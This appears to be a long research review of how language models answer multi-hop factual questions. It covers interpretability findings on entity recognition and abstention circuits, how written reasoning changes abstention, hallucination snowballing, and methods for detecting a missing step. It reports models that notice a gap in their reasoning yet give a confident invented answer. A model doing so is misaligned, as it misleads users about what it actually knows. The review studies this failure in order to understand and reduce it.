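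Among questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, and where both the final answer and the first bridge entity were readable, the final answer appeared first in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. Readings from early layers are noisy because a common name, such as that of a country, can come up by chance. But the pattern remained in the averages after the researchers discarded the descriptions least related to the question.

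Their explanation is that a model follows several paths to an answer at once:

P(answer) ≈ P(chain path) × P(all hops right) + P(direct path) × P(answer, given the direct path) + other paths

On the direct path, the question's wording brings up likely answers before the model has worked out the bridge. An entity can be readable in a hidden state without affecting the reply, so the researchers also disrupted activations to see which ones affected it. In GPT-J, disrupting the early layers at the end of the question did more damage than disrupting them at the starting entity, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, the end of the question mattered much less. Direct recall therefore seems to matter more in weaker models and on longer chains, but the evidence comes from only two models. Direct recall is also a plausible source of the shortcut guess "Vienna".

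The study also covers questions where the model failed at least one of the single hops. In these questions, early bridge entities were readable at the starting entity much less often than when the model knew every fact. If the model didn't know an architect, for example, the name would be missing where it normally appears. Liu and colleagues didn't record whether the models abstained on such questions, so it is unclear whether the missing information affected their replies.

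### Knowing both facts but failing to combine them

A model can also fail a chain when it knows every fact in it. In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) measured this with chains from the database Wikidata, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" They first asked about each step separately and dropped any chain where the model got one wrong. They also removed chains with obvious shortcuts, such as a direct link in the database between two non-consecutive entities.

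With reasoning modes off, recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models answered only 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions correctly from memory, and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains, all three models answered every two-hop question correctly and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. The difficulty at two hops therefore lies in combining facts from memory. Longer chains also caused errors when the facts were in the prompt, with accuracy falling to between 4% and 29% at six hops.

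The product rule predicts near 100% accuracy on chains where the model answers every hop correctly. To fit these results, the rule needs another factor for the chance that the model combines the facts it knows.

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions like the town hall one. It knows the architect in half of them, and in 90% of those it also knows the birthplace, so it has both facts for 450 questions. At the two-hop rates in *ImplicitHop*, it would answer between 167 and 288 of these 450 correctly. Ignoring lucky guesses, 23% to 34% of its failures would be on questions where it knew both facts.

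The counts in Liu and colleagues support the same conclusion. Llama 3 got 2,214 questions wrong, but it had answered all the single hops correctly for 1,294 of them (58%). For the weaker GPT-J, the share was 34% (842 of 2,469). A missing fact is a less likely explanation for a failed chain when the model knows more facts.

#### Why the second lookup fails

Balesni and colleagues used invented facts to rule out memorised answers. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on separate statements, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the individual facts but did no better than chance when they had to say immediately where Russ's spouse was born. Forcing Llama 3 to store the facts in the right order across its layers didn't help.

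Accuracy rose above chance when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. It also rose when one fact was real and the other invented. For example, after learning a fictional person's favourite programming language, Llama 3 could sometimes give that language's release year or creator. For these two-hop questions, it recalled the invented fact more than 99% of the time and the real one about 65% of the time, but it answered only about 20% of the questions correctly. If it had combined the facts automatically, it would have answered close to 65%.

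Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model learns to represent Hay in one form when she is the answer to a question and in another when a question is about her. The first lookup produces the answer form, which the second lookup may not be able to use.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in an eight-layer model trained from scratch on symbolic facts. The model learned every fact individually, but only some of the facts also appeared in its two-hop training questions. It could combine facts in new pairs if the second fact had appeared in those questions. If the second fact had only appeared on its own, the model always failed, even though its fifth layer contained the correct bridge entity.

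Their explanation is that, on single-fact questions, the lower layers have already found the answer, so the upper layers learn only to pass it to the output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to do a lookup they never learned. Running the hidden states through the same layers a second time solved the problem in this small model. Large models trained on ordinary text may differ, but the result shows how a model could recall Ida Lorenz, have her birthplace, Graz, stored in its weights, and still give the wrong city. Writing out the steps avoids the problem because the bridge entity's name becomes part of the model's input.

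### A default to decline

If the model recalls no architect at all, it still has to decline to answer, which seems to be Claude's starting point. In a summary of its research on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic reports the counter-intuitive finding that the model declines to answer by default. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, circuits for "known entities" override this default, sometimes incorrectly.

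An online review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the basketball player Michael Jordan as an example of a name familiar enough to suppress a refusal. It adds that the name of Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, might also do this, even when the model lacks the knowledge to answer. On this account, a model sometimes invents an answer because it recognises a name but doesn't know the fact needed to answer the question.

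Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues had earlier found signals of this kind in Google's Gemma 2 models (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024). They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then searched the hidden state at the end of the entity's name for features that were active for only one of the two groups.

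Some features were active for known entities and others for unknown ones. Both kinds appeared most clearly in the middle layers, and the best ones worked for all four types of entity. One "unknown" feature was active for the made-up titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while a "known" feature was active for the real titles "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". On 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, the "unknown" features were more active and the "known" features less so.

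To test whether these features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma chat model 100 questions about unknown entities of each type. When they strengthened the "unknown" feature, the model refused to answer almost every time. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it turned a refusal about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, into an invented answer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

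The artificial boosts were about twice as large as the hidden state. They show that the features can control refusal, but not how much they do so at normal strength. Removing the direction is better evidence of their effect at normal strength, because it adds nothing to the model.

The "unknown" feature also weakens the attention heads that normally carry facts from the entity's name to the end of the question, where the model forms its answer. So an unfamiliar name seems to make the model less likely to retrieve a fact and more likely to decline to answer.

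These results concern whether the model recognises an entity, not whether it can recall a particular fact about it. An entity counted as known if the model got two facts about it right, even if it got others wrong. A model could easily give a city's population and river correctly but fail to name the architect of its town hall.

### The commit-abstain circuit

Why does a model answer when it has internal signs that it shouldn't? Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, approached this by analysing the moment just before the first token of the reply. At that point, the model has given every possible next token a score. The researchers listed 17 tokens that usually open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and the "I" of "I don't know", and treated all others as opening an answer. They then defined a margin:

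margin = highest score of an answering token − highest score of an abstaining token

A positive margin favours answering and a negative one favours abstaining. The sign matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. In most of the exceptions, the model began to answer and then changed course.

#### Splitting the margin

Each attention head and MLP sublayer adds something to the final hidden state, so the margin can be written as a sum:

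margin = constant terms + contribution of component 1 + … + contribution of component K

One question was whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The dataset labels this as an open research problem, but Llama 3.2 3B answered "yes", with a margin of +7.94. By this accounting, a single MLP sublayer in layer 19 contributed +8.27, and the rest of the model contributed −0.33, slightly in favour of abstaining.

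#### Finding the components that matter

To find out which components influence the decision, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate a gate that scales its output between 0 and 1. They adjusted all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued in two runs, one with pressure to open every gate and the other with pressure to close them.

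The gates of irrelevant components opened or closed according to the pressure on them. A component counted as commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open under pressure to close, and as abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed under pressure to open. These two kinds of component made up the commit-abstain circuit, which contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%. The circuit on its own reproduced the sign of the margin in 88% of cases.

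The two labels are easy to misread because they depend on how a component's contribution differs between answerable and unanswerable questions. A component can favour answering on both and still get the abstention label. In an example from the paper, such a component adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones.

#### Results on ten models

The researchers tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from five families. They used three sets of 1,000 questions: KUQ, where the unanswerable questions have no established answer; SQuAD 2.0, where the passage doesn't contain the answer; and MuSiQue, with one supporting document removed.

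The margin helped distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions in every case. In pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, it was higher for the answerable one 81% of the time on average, against 50% by chance. But the margin favoured answering for 27% of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

On the multi-hop questions from MuSiQue, the share was only about 10%. But the margin also favoured abstaining on about 42% of the MuSiQue questions whose documents were complete, so the low rate of unsupported answers comes partly from a general tendency to abstain on these questions.

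The timing of the abstention signal may explain why models sometimes fail to abstain. On unanswerable questions, contributions in favour of answering built up through roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually abstained. When it did abstain, the margin in favour of answering dropped sharply only after those layers. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the abstention signal arrives late and is often too weak to reverse this build-up.

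Their interventions support this only in part. When they amplified commitment-promoting components up to threefold, wrongful abstentions fell from 32% to 21%. When they amplified abstention-promoting components, unsupported answers fell from 30% to 20%. At much higher amplification, wrongful abstentions almost disappeared, but unsupported answers stayed well above zero.

As expected, removing the abstention-promoting components made the model answer more often. It switched from abstaining to answering on 17.1% of all test items and from answering to abstaining on 7.8%. But removing the commitment-promoting components also made it answer more often, with 31.7% of items switching to answers and only 3.4% switching to abstentions. If these components simply pushed the model to answer, removing them should have made it abstain more often. The researchers' explanation is that they help the model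 distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, which fits how the gating method selects them.

#### A policy that reads the circuit

The researchers also trained a small neural network to decide whether to answer or abstain. Its inputs were the separate contributions of the circuit's components, which add up to the margin. On held-out questions, it raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4%. A linear classifier on the same inputs did almost as well, so most of the gain comes from keeping the contributions separate.

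The results behind the average differ widely between the three test sets. The table gives both kinds of error, averaged over the ten models and calculated from the paper's accuracy and recall figures.

| Test set | Answers an unanswerable question: margin → policy | Abstains on an answerable question: margin → policy |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 35% → 8% | 24% → 7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 42% → 39% | 25% → 12% |
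| MuSiQue | 12% → 26% | 47% → 19% |

On MuSiQue, the policy more than doubled the rate of unsupported answers. In Llama 3.2 3B, the rate rose from about 8% to 44%. The policy as tested therefore doesn't make models more likely to stop at a missing hop. It still made more correct decisions overall, 77.4% instead of 70.4%, because it abstained far less often on questions that the model could answer. This trade-off comes from a threshold that treats unsupported answers and unnecessary abstentions as equally bad. A stricter threshold could reduce unsupported answers.

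It did best on KUQ, where the wording of a question can show that nobody knows the answer. Wagner found that a classifier could separate answerable from unanswerable questions by vocabulary alone, which is a reason to be careful with that result. The gain was much smaller on MuSiQue, where questions are unanswerable because a document is missing and the wording gives no such clue.

The policy also improved accuracy by an average of 6.9 percentage points on two datasets it hadn't trained on. However, Nguyen and colleagues' account covers only unanswerable questions and excludes wrong answers to answerable ones. It therefore doesn't cover the town hall of X, because a question about a real architect counts as answerable when the model has no documents.

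### Directions for abstention

Models abstain for different reasons, and the internal signals for these reasons seem to overlap. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared abstention due to ambiguous questions, missing knowledge and harmful requests, counting safety refusals as abstention. For each reason, they wrote 64 pairs of questions that differ in one slot. In one missing-knowledge pair, the model is asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that doesn't exist.

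They then averaged the model's activations over each side of the pairs and subtracted one average from the other:

abstention direction = mean activation when the model should abstain − mean activation when it should answer

The researchers scaled the three directions to the same length, then added them to the activations of Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, or subtracted them. In the middle layers, adding a direction made the model abstain more, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The pattern was nearly the same with thinking mode on and off.

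Each direction also affected abstention for the other two reasons, and the directions partly pointed the same way. The shared part could be the model's preparation to decline for any reason, while other parts of the activations still distinguish the reasons. The overlap would then be compatible with Wagner's evidence that unanswerable questions and gaps in knowledge show up differently inside a model.

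The question about who wrote *Starlight Reverie* concerns a book that doesn't exist. Its name is unfamiliar to the model, so the direction may partly capture the same lack of recognition that Ferrando and colleagues found. Itai and colleagues didn't test real entities about which the model lacks one fact, or questions with more than one hop.

### Does a familiar starting point suppress abstention?

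These findings suggest a hypothesis about chains. The question about the town hall names the town but not the architect, Ida Lorenz. If the model recognises the town, this may switch off its default to decline, and no unfamiliar name appears later in the question to switch it back on. The model would then answer with whatever city the direct path brings up.

The hypothesis is easy to test on a model that recognises X but knows neither who designed its town hall nor anything about the architect, Ida Lorenz. If the hypothesis is right, the model should decline the question "Where was Ida Lorenz born?" more often than "Where was the architect of the town hall of X born?", because only the first question contains the unfamiliar name.

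Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The recognition features are active at the end of an entity's name, so they can respond to the town without any information about the architect. Removing the "unknown" feature made refusals much rarer, which suggests that an unfamiliar name is an important trigger for declining. In the commit-abstain experiments, support for answering built up well before the signal to abstain took effect, as it would if the model recognized the town first. But nobody has identified that early support as a response to familiar names, so the timing could have other explanations.

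Other results weaken the case. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, even with a very large boost. The phrase "the architect of the town hall of X" might also produce its own signal when the lookup fails. The bridge entity is normally readable in the model's hidden states while it processes such a question, but Liu and colleagues found it much less readable when a fact was missing. A model could in principle use this drop in readability as a signal to abstain.

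The model might instead answer because a plausible city is already available, even if it barely recognises the town. A question about the architect's birthplace always calls for a city, and Vienna is an obvious candidate for any Austrian building. On this view, whether the model abstains should depend mostly on how easily the question suggests an answer, and less on how well the model knows the starting entity.

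Separating these explanations requires four groups of questions, covering buildings in familiar and obscure towns, with architects the model can and can't name in each. Otherwise fame would distort the comparison, because a model is more likely to know who designed a building in a famous place. The model would also need to know every architect's birthplace, so that the only step it could be missing is the one from building to architect. If a familiar town makes the model less likely to abstain, it should invent answers more often about an obscure hall in Vienna than about an equally obscure hall in a village.

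The next step would be to weaken the "known" signal at the town's name and see whether the model abstains more often when it doesn't know the architect, but not when it does. None of the studies described here tested how recognizing the starting name affects abstention when the bridge is unknown. Ferrando and colleagues used questions about a single named entity. Nguyen and colleagues removed documents from multi-hop questions but didn't vary how familiar the starting entity was. In the Dallas example, the model knew the facts in the chain.

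## Does reasoning in writing make models admit a gap or invent a fact?

Written reasoning makes most models more accurate when they have the facts they need, but in most tests it makes them less likely to abstain when they don't. Often a model writes in its reasoning that something is missing and then gives a definite answer anyway. Much of this evidence comes from maths problems with a detail removed. A test from October 2026 is closer to this report's subject because its questions are about real facts that appeared too late for the models to learn.

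### Two expectations

Any chatbot will write out its steps if the prompt asks for them. Developers also train reasoning models to write a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and many recent models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off.

There is good reason to think that reasoning in writing should expose a gap. A model that answers the town hall question immediately only has to name a city, and it can always guess Vienna. Writing out the steps requires it to complete a sentence like "The architect of the town hall of X was" with a name it doesn't know. It can stop there and reply that it doesn't know who designed the building.

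The model can also guess the architect's name and write "Karl Brenner". The name then becomes part of the text the model works from, just as if the user had supplied it, and the next step is to recall where Karl Brenner was born. The model might still stop there, since Ferrando and colleagues found that unfamiliar names make models more likely to decline. But if it guesses a famous architect such as Otto Wagner, it probably won't stop. It would then answer "Vienna", and the only false step would be the one linking Wagner to the building.

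*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example of a sound step built on a false one. The question is how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The reasoning correctly subtracts the launch year from 2025, but gives that year as 1992 instead of 1990.

### What reasoning adds when facts are missing

For each four-hop question in *Omanic*, Gu and colleagues counted how many of the hops a model got wrong when asked about each one separately. They then compared accuracy on the whole question with and without written reasoning. On average across models, written reasoning raised accuracy by 21.9 percentage points when the model had every hop right. The gain shrank with each additional wrong hop, and with three wrong, written reasoning lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

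So written reasoning helped models combine facts they had, which they often fail to do in a single pass, but it did not compensate for facts they lacked. Gu and colleagues call this a knowledge floor. Some of the wrong hops come from failed calculations rather than missing facts, but they also leave the next hop without a correct input.

The table gives the error rate on each hop, with the correct answers to earlier hops filled in.

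| Model and prompt | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct answer | 14.4% | 13.0% | 15.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.4, written reasoning | 6.2% | 4.3% | 7.3% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct answer | 9.4% | 11.7% | 12.5% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, written reasoning | 6.4% | 4.1% | 6.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, direct answer | 10.7% | 12.6% | 14.0% | 33.8% |
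| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, written reasoning | 5.6% | 3.7% | 8.3% | 21.6% |

The last hop is the hardest even with correct inputs. When models had to use their own earlier answers instead, the average error rate on the last hop rose by 4.7 points, to 33.0% for direct answers. The increase was fairly small, presumably because the earlier answers were mostly right. Written reasoning lowered the error rate at every hop, but errors still accumulated along the chain.

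*Omanic* can't show whether writing out the steps makes a model stop when it doesn't know one. It prompts models for one of four letters or for a final answer, without giving them an option to decline.

#### Facts that are stored but hard to reach

The table also shows that written reasoning reduced errors on single hops, where there is little to combine. This may be because it helps models recall facts they have stored but can't produce immediately. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning lets models reach answers they would almost never reach without it, even in many attempts. Most of this gain comes from better recall, and much less comes from splitting questions into hops. The extra text gives the model more computation, and the related facts it writes down make the right one easier to recall.

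Whether a fact counts as unknown to a model therefore depends partly on whether the model is allowed to reason before answering. A model that can't name the town hall's architect immediately might recall Ida Lorenz after listing other buildings in the town.

If the model never stored the link between Lorenz and the building, it can only use the same list to guess. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives an example of how such a guess can be right. A model may not have stored where the band Oasis played its first show, but it may infer the correct answer from knowing that Oasis formed in Manchester and that a club there called the Boardwalk hosted early gigs by new bands. By similar reasoning, a model could credit X's town hall to whoever designed most of the region's public buildings. Once the model has written that name, nothing distinguishes it from a name it recalled. *Thinking to Recall*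 also found that invented intermediate facts made the final answer less likely to be correct.

### Building on an early mistake

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed that one false statement can lead a model to make others that it would otherwise avoid. The researchers asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 (the model behind ChatGPT at the time) 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A third were about whether a number is prime, a third about whether any US senator had both represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and a third about whether a list of flights connected two cities.

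GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time and then justified the answer. When asked whether a senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 answered "yes" and named John P. Hale. In a separate conversation, it correctly stated that Hale went to Bowdoin. Because it had already answered "yes", GPT-4 needed a senator to support that answer, and it made a false claim about a real one. When asked separately, GPT-4 recognised 87% of the false claims in its own explanations, and GPT-3.5 recognised 67%. When Zhang and colleagues published the work at a conference in 2024, they added Meta's LLaMA2-70B-chat, which recognised 94%.

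GPT-4 answered only about 17% of the questions correctly, but a tendency to start with the wrong word would be enough to produce that score, because all the questions within each set had the same right answer (in one set, every number was prime).

Asking the models to think step by step removed most of the errors, including every error on the senator questions. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim. In one flight problem, GPT-3.5 listed three onward flights from a city that had two, and chose the one that didn't exist.

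These models had, or could work out, everything they needed. But a model that doesn't know who designed the town hall of X may not correct the claim that Karl Brenner did, even when asked about it separately. His name would then be an invention caused by an ordinary knowledge gap, and only false statements that the model makes to fit it would count as snowballing.

#### Do newer models still do this?

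Models that reason in writing still commit to early mistakes, though they now tend to do so in the reasoning instead of in the first word of the answer. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) examined 484 wrong answers to maths problems and classified 89% of them as traps, in which the model builds on an early mistake and never recovers. The share was 93% for a small Qwen model and 80% for GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of two open models from OpenAI. The sample leaves out cases where a model caught its mistake and got the problem right.

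*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) describes one kind of factual error as very common in reasoning models. The model has the relevant knowledge, but the context built up in its reasoning leads it to state something false.

*PHRBench* (2026) tested how 18 models continue from a hallucinated premise. The models usually went along with the premise or avoided it, and explicit corrections were fairly rare. Larger models corrected the premise more often, but a correction didn't guarantee a right answer.

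Errors can also become harder to notice as a model reworks them. *The Hallucination Snowball* planted 346 false facts in a chain of four AI agents doing financial analysis, where a false figure is first used in a calculation and then described in prose. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of the errors at the first stage and 50.9% at the last. Similarly, "Karl Brenner designed the town hall of X" is easier to check than a paragraph about Vienna's influence on his work.

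### Doubt that never reaches the answer

*AbstentionBench* provided early evidence that training models to reason makes them worse at abstaining. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including multi-hop questions from MuSiQue, medical cases with too little detail and maths problems with their context deleted. Kirichenko and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 Distill with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. In each pair, the first is a reasoning model trained from the second.

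On questions they should have declined to answer, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less in maths and science, where reasoning training improves accuracy most. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also reduced abstention in a separate family of models.

Kirichenko and colleagues then varied how long s1.1 could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. As the limit rose, the model became more accurate on answerable questions, but it abstained about as often on one set of maths problems and less often on another. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

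The reasoning traces contained more doubt than the final answers. The models may have recognised the problem and ignored it, but some of the doubt is a habit of style rather than a sign of a missing fact. When the judge model read the traces as well as the answers, it also found "abstentions" on more of the questions that did have an answer, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to write "Wait" and criticise itself.

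In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for better evidence that models recognise when a problem can't be answered. They gave five open reasoning models unanswerable maths problems and told them to reply "I don't know" when information was missing. The models did so on 17% to 54% of the problems. On the rest, they either invented the missing detail, such as a $9.99 handling charge, or kept reconsidering the problem until they ran out of tokens.

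The researchers interrupted the failed attempts partway through and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where the model had run out of tokens, it correctly abstained at one of these interruptions. When asked why the question was unanswerable, it could also often explain what was wrong with the problem, though that wording reveals that something is wrong.

#### Noticing versus stopping

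Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, used a judge model to record separately whether the reasoning in each trace recognised that information was missing and whether the final answer abstained. They also tried prompting the model to verify that it had all the necessary information before solving the problem.

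The table uses the detection and abstention rates to split the replies into three outcomes. This assumes that a model never abstained without first detecting the problem, which held in all 200 abstentions that people checked.

| Model and prompt | Didn't notice | Noticed but answered | Noticed and abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, ordinary prompt | 54.7% | 26.7% | 18.6% |
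| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, "check first" prompt | 43.5% | 3.8% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, ordinary prompt | 47.1% | 31.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, "check first" prompt | 27.2% | 7.0% | 65.8% |

With the ordinary prompt, both models still answered about 60% of the questions on which they had identified the gap. They also failed to identify the gap roughly half the time, so answering despite an identified gap is only part of the problem. The "check first" prompt nearly eliminated answers that contradicted the model's reasoning, but it helped less with gaps the models had missed.

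Models also tend to notice the gap early. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that reasoning models identified the missing information within about the first quarter of a trace. They then kept reasoning, although the prompt had told them to abstain and stop as soon as possible. The ordinary versions of the same models were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were better at answering. These were open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

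### When the fact exists but the model can't know it

These tests mostly use questions with a flaw that a careful reader could find, though *AbstentionBench* also includes some about recent events. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) instead uses real facts that a model can't have learned. Its 300 unanswerable questions are about features of the video game Minecraft that the game's wiki documented only after March 2025. One is how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but a model trained before the item existed can't know that. Another 700 questions have answers in the older wiki pages.

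The researchers ran 13 models with thinking on and off, which isolates the effect of thinking better than comparing two differently trained models. When the models were given no documents, thinking significantly lowered the rate of correct abstention for eight of them, by 14 percentage points on average, and significantly raised it for none. Abstention was rare in this condition, at 17.1% across all the models and settings tested.

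However, most of the lost abstentions became denials that the item exists, and fewer became invented figures. In a run with documents, Qwen3 32B in thinking mode called copper horse armor "not a recognized item in the game" and gave its protection as 0 points. The equivalent reply to the town hall question would be that X has no town hall. Thakur and colleagues count such a denial as a failure because the model can't verify it. Their result for thinking changes if denials count as abstentions, so it depends on treating "that doesn't exist" as worse than "I don't know", which it clearly is for a user looking at the item on screen.

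When the models received five passages from the older wiki pages, the average rate of correct abstention rose to 56.4%, and the effect of thinking varied across models. The rate fell to 46.4% when the models could judge whether the passages were sufficient and request more. Checking the evidence in writing doesn't help if the model responds to a gap by collecting more related material and answering from that.

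These questions differ from the town hall question in that "copper horse armor" is a new name, which may itself lead a model to conclude that the item doesn't exist. The town hall question contains nothing unfamiliar, so a model that reasons about it may be more likely to name an architect than to deny that there was one.

#### Does more thinking make it worse?

The amount of thinking has no consistent effect on how often models invent facts. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compared each model's answers to factual questions at different levels of thinking effort. More thinking generally led to more hallucinations in GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but to fewer in Grok-3 mini and a distilled DeepSeek model. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b showed confirmation bias and gave overconfident false answers.

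Results in other fields are also mixed. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests whether models decline instructions that a robot can't properly carry out, and GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning levels. In the psychiatric cases of *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a premature diagnosis 24.2% of the time with thinking off, 18.9% with a budget of 128 tokens and 23.2% with 2,048. The smaller budget seems to have helped a little, but most of the improvement disappeared with the larger one.

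### When writing out the steps helps

Written reasoning helps most when a model has every fact in the chain but can't combine them at once, or has a fact that it can't immediately recall.

When a model doesn't know the architect, the order of its reasoning seems to matter more than the length. A model that first lists the facts it needs and checks whether it has each one can stop before it commits to an answer. The "check first" prompt had this effect, but it modestly reduced correct answers to well-formed questions, from 91.8% to 89.1% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 94.0% for the Qwen model. The prompt may work less well for the town hall question. Those models could look for a missing detail in the text of the problem, but here the model would have to judge its own memory, and it may be unable to tell a plausible name from a remembered one.

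Written reasoning is most likely to hide the gap when the invented name is plausible and the remaining hops are easy, because every later step then looks sound. Chen and colleagues point out that chatbot interfaces often summarise the reasoning or hide parts of it, so users may never see a doubt that the model leaves out of its answer. Showing the whole reasoning would only partly help, because several of the nine experienced users they surveyed couldn't connect conclusions to their premises in a long trace. A short answer that names the architect would be more useful, because the user could look up Karl Brenner and find that he doesn't exist.

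## Can a missing step be detected before the model answers?

A model that is guessing tends to give different answers to different wordings of the same question. Comparing those answers usually catches more errors than asking the model whether it is sure. But it misses errors that the model repeats every time, and it doesn't show which step failed. Checking each step separately can show that, although researchers have mostly tried this on questions that come with documents.

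Most of the methods below need only the model's replies. Detectors that use internal activations need access to the model's weights, which users of most commercial models don't have.

### Asking, showing examples and sampling

The easiest check is to ask the model whether it is sure. In the version Madhwal and colleagues tested, the model answers, sees its answer again and must say yes or no when asked if it is sure. A "no" counts as an abstention.

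Other versions ask for a confidence between 0 and 1, which gives a finer scale but not necessarily a better signal. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B state its confidence in its answers to 2,417 MuSiQue questions, with the documents supplied. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Stated confidence scored 0.69. Asking for a direct answer ten times and counting how often the most common one came up scored 0.72, and the same method with written reasoning scored 0.77.

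Another option is to show the model when to decline. Madhwal and colleagues put 15 examples before each question and chose them separately for each model. Eleven were questions the model had answered correctly, and four were questions it had answered incorrectly, with "I don't know" in place of the wrong answer.

Sampling means asking the same question several times with some randomness in the replies. Madhwal and colleagues collected seven answers and abstained unless at least four agreed. Semantic entropy is a graded version of this, which groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are:

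entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c. The entropy is zero when every answer means the same thing.

### Sure of the city, guessing the architect

All of these checks concern the final answer, which can look reliable when the bridge entity is a guess. Suppose a model works through the town hall question ten times. It names Karl Brenner as the architect three times, Otto Wagner three times and four other people once each. It gives Vienna as the birthplace of Brenner, Wagner and two of the others, and Linz for the remaining two. The model's confidence in Vienna is then a sum over all the architects it might name:

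P(Vienna) = Σ P(architect) × P(Vienna, given that architect) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

A majority vote would accept "Vienna", which got eight of the ten votes, although the right answer, Graz, got none. No architect got more than three votes, and the entropy is 1.64 for the architects, compared with 0.50 for the cities.

The problem is worst when many possible bridges lead to the same answer. If the question asked for the architect's exact date of birth, the ten runs would probably give about six different dates, and sampling would expose the guess.

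Asking "Are you sure?" can fail for a related reason. Once the model has written that Otto Wagner designed the hall, it may check only whether Wagner was born in Vienna. *HyperProve* (2026) describes a real case of this kind of error in a system that searches documents. The correct chain ran from California to Samuel Brannan, then Sacramento, then Rio Linda. The system accepted Francis J. Banfield, a plausible but unsupported answer, in place of Brannan. It then found coherent evidence about New York City and answered "New Jersey". *THOR* (2026) describes such chains as "hard to detect from any single hop", because each later step fits the one before it.

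### Comparing direct and decomposed answers

Madhwal and colleagues looked for a better signal by asking each question in three ways, all without documents:

- The direct prompt asks the whole question and requests only the final answer.
- The assistive prompt adds the full list of sub-questions and a few worked examples. The model answers every sub-question in a single reply.
- The incremental prompt sends each sub-question separately, with the earlier answer filled in. When the model reads "In which city was Karl Brenner born?", it can't see the question about the town hall.

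All three prompts instruct the model to give its best answer even if it is unsure, so any abstention comes from comparing the answers afterwards.

The 1,433 questions came from six datasets: Mintaka (298), FRAMES (293), MuSiQue (282), HotpotQA (274), CRAG (163) and Bamboogle (123). The researchers removed questions that were ambiguous or whose answers change over time, and checked every decomposition by hand. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the nine models tested, to judge whether answers were correct and whether two answers meant the same thing.

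#### Decomposition helps weaker models most

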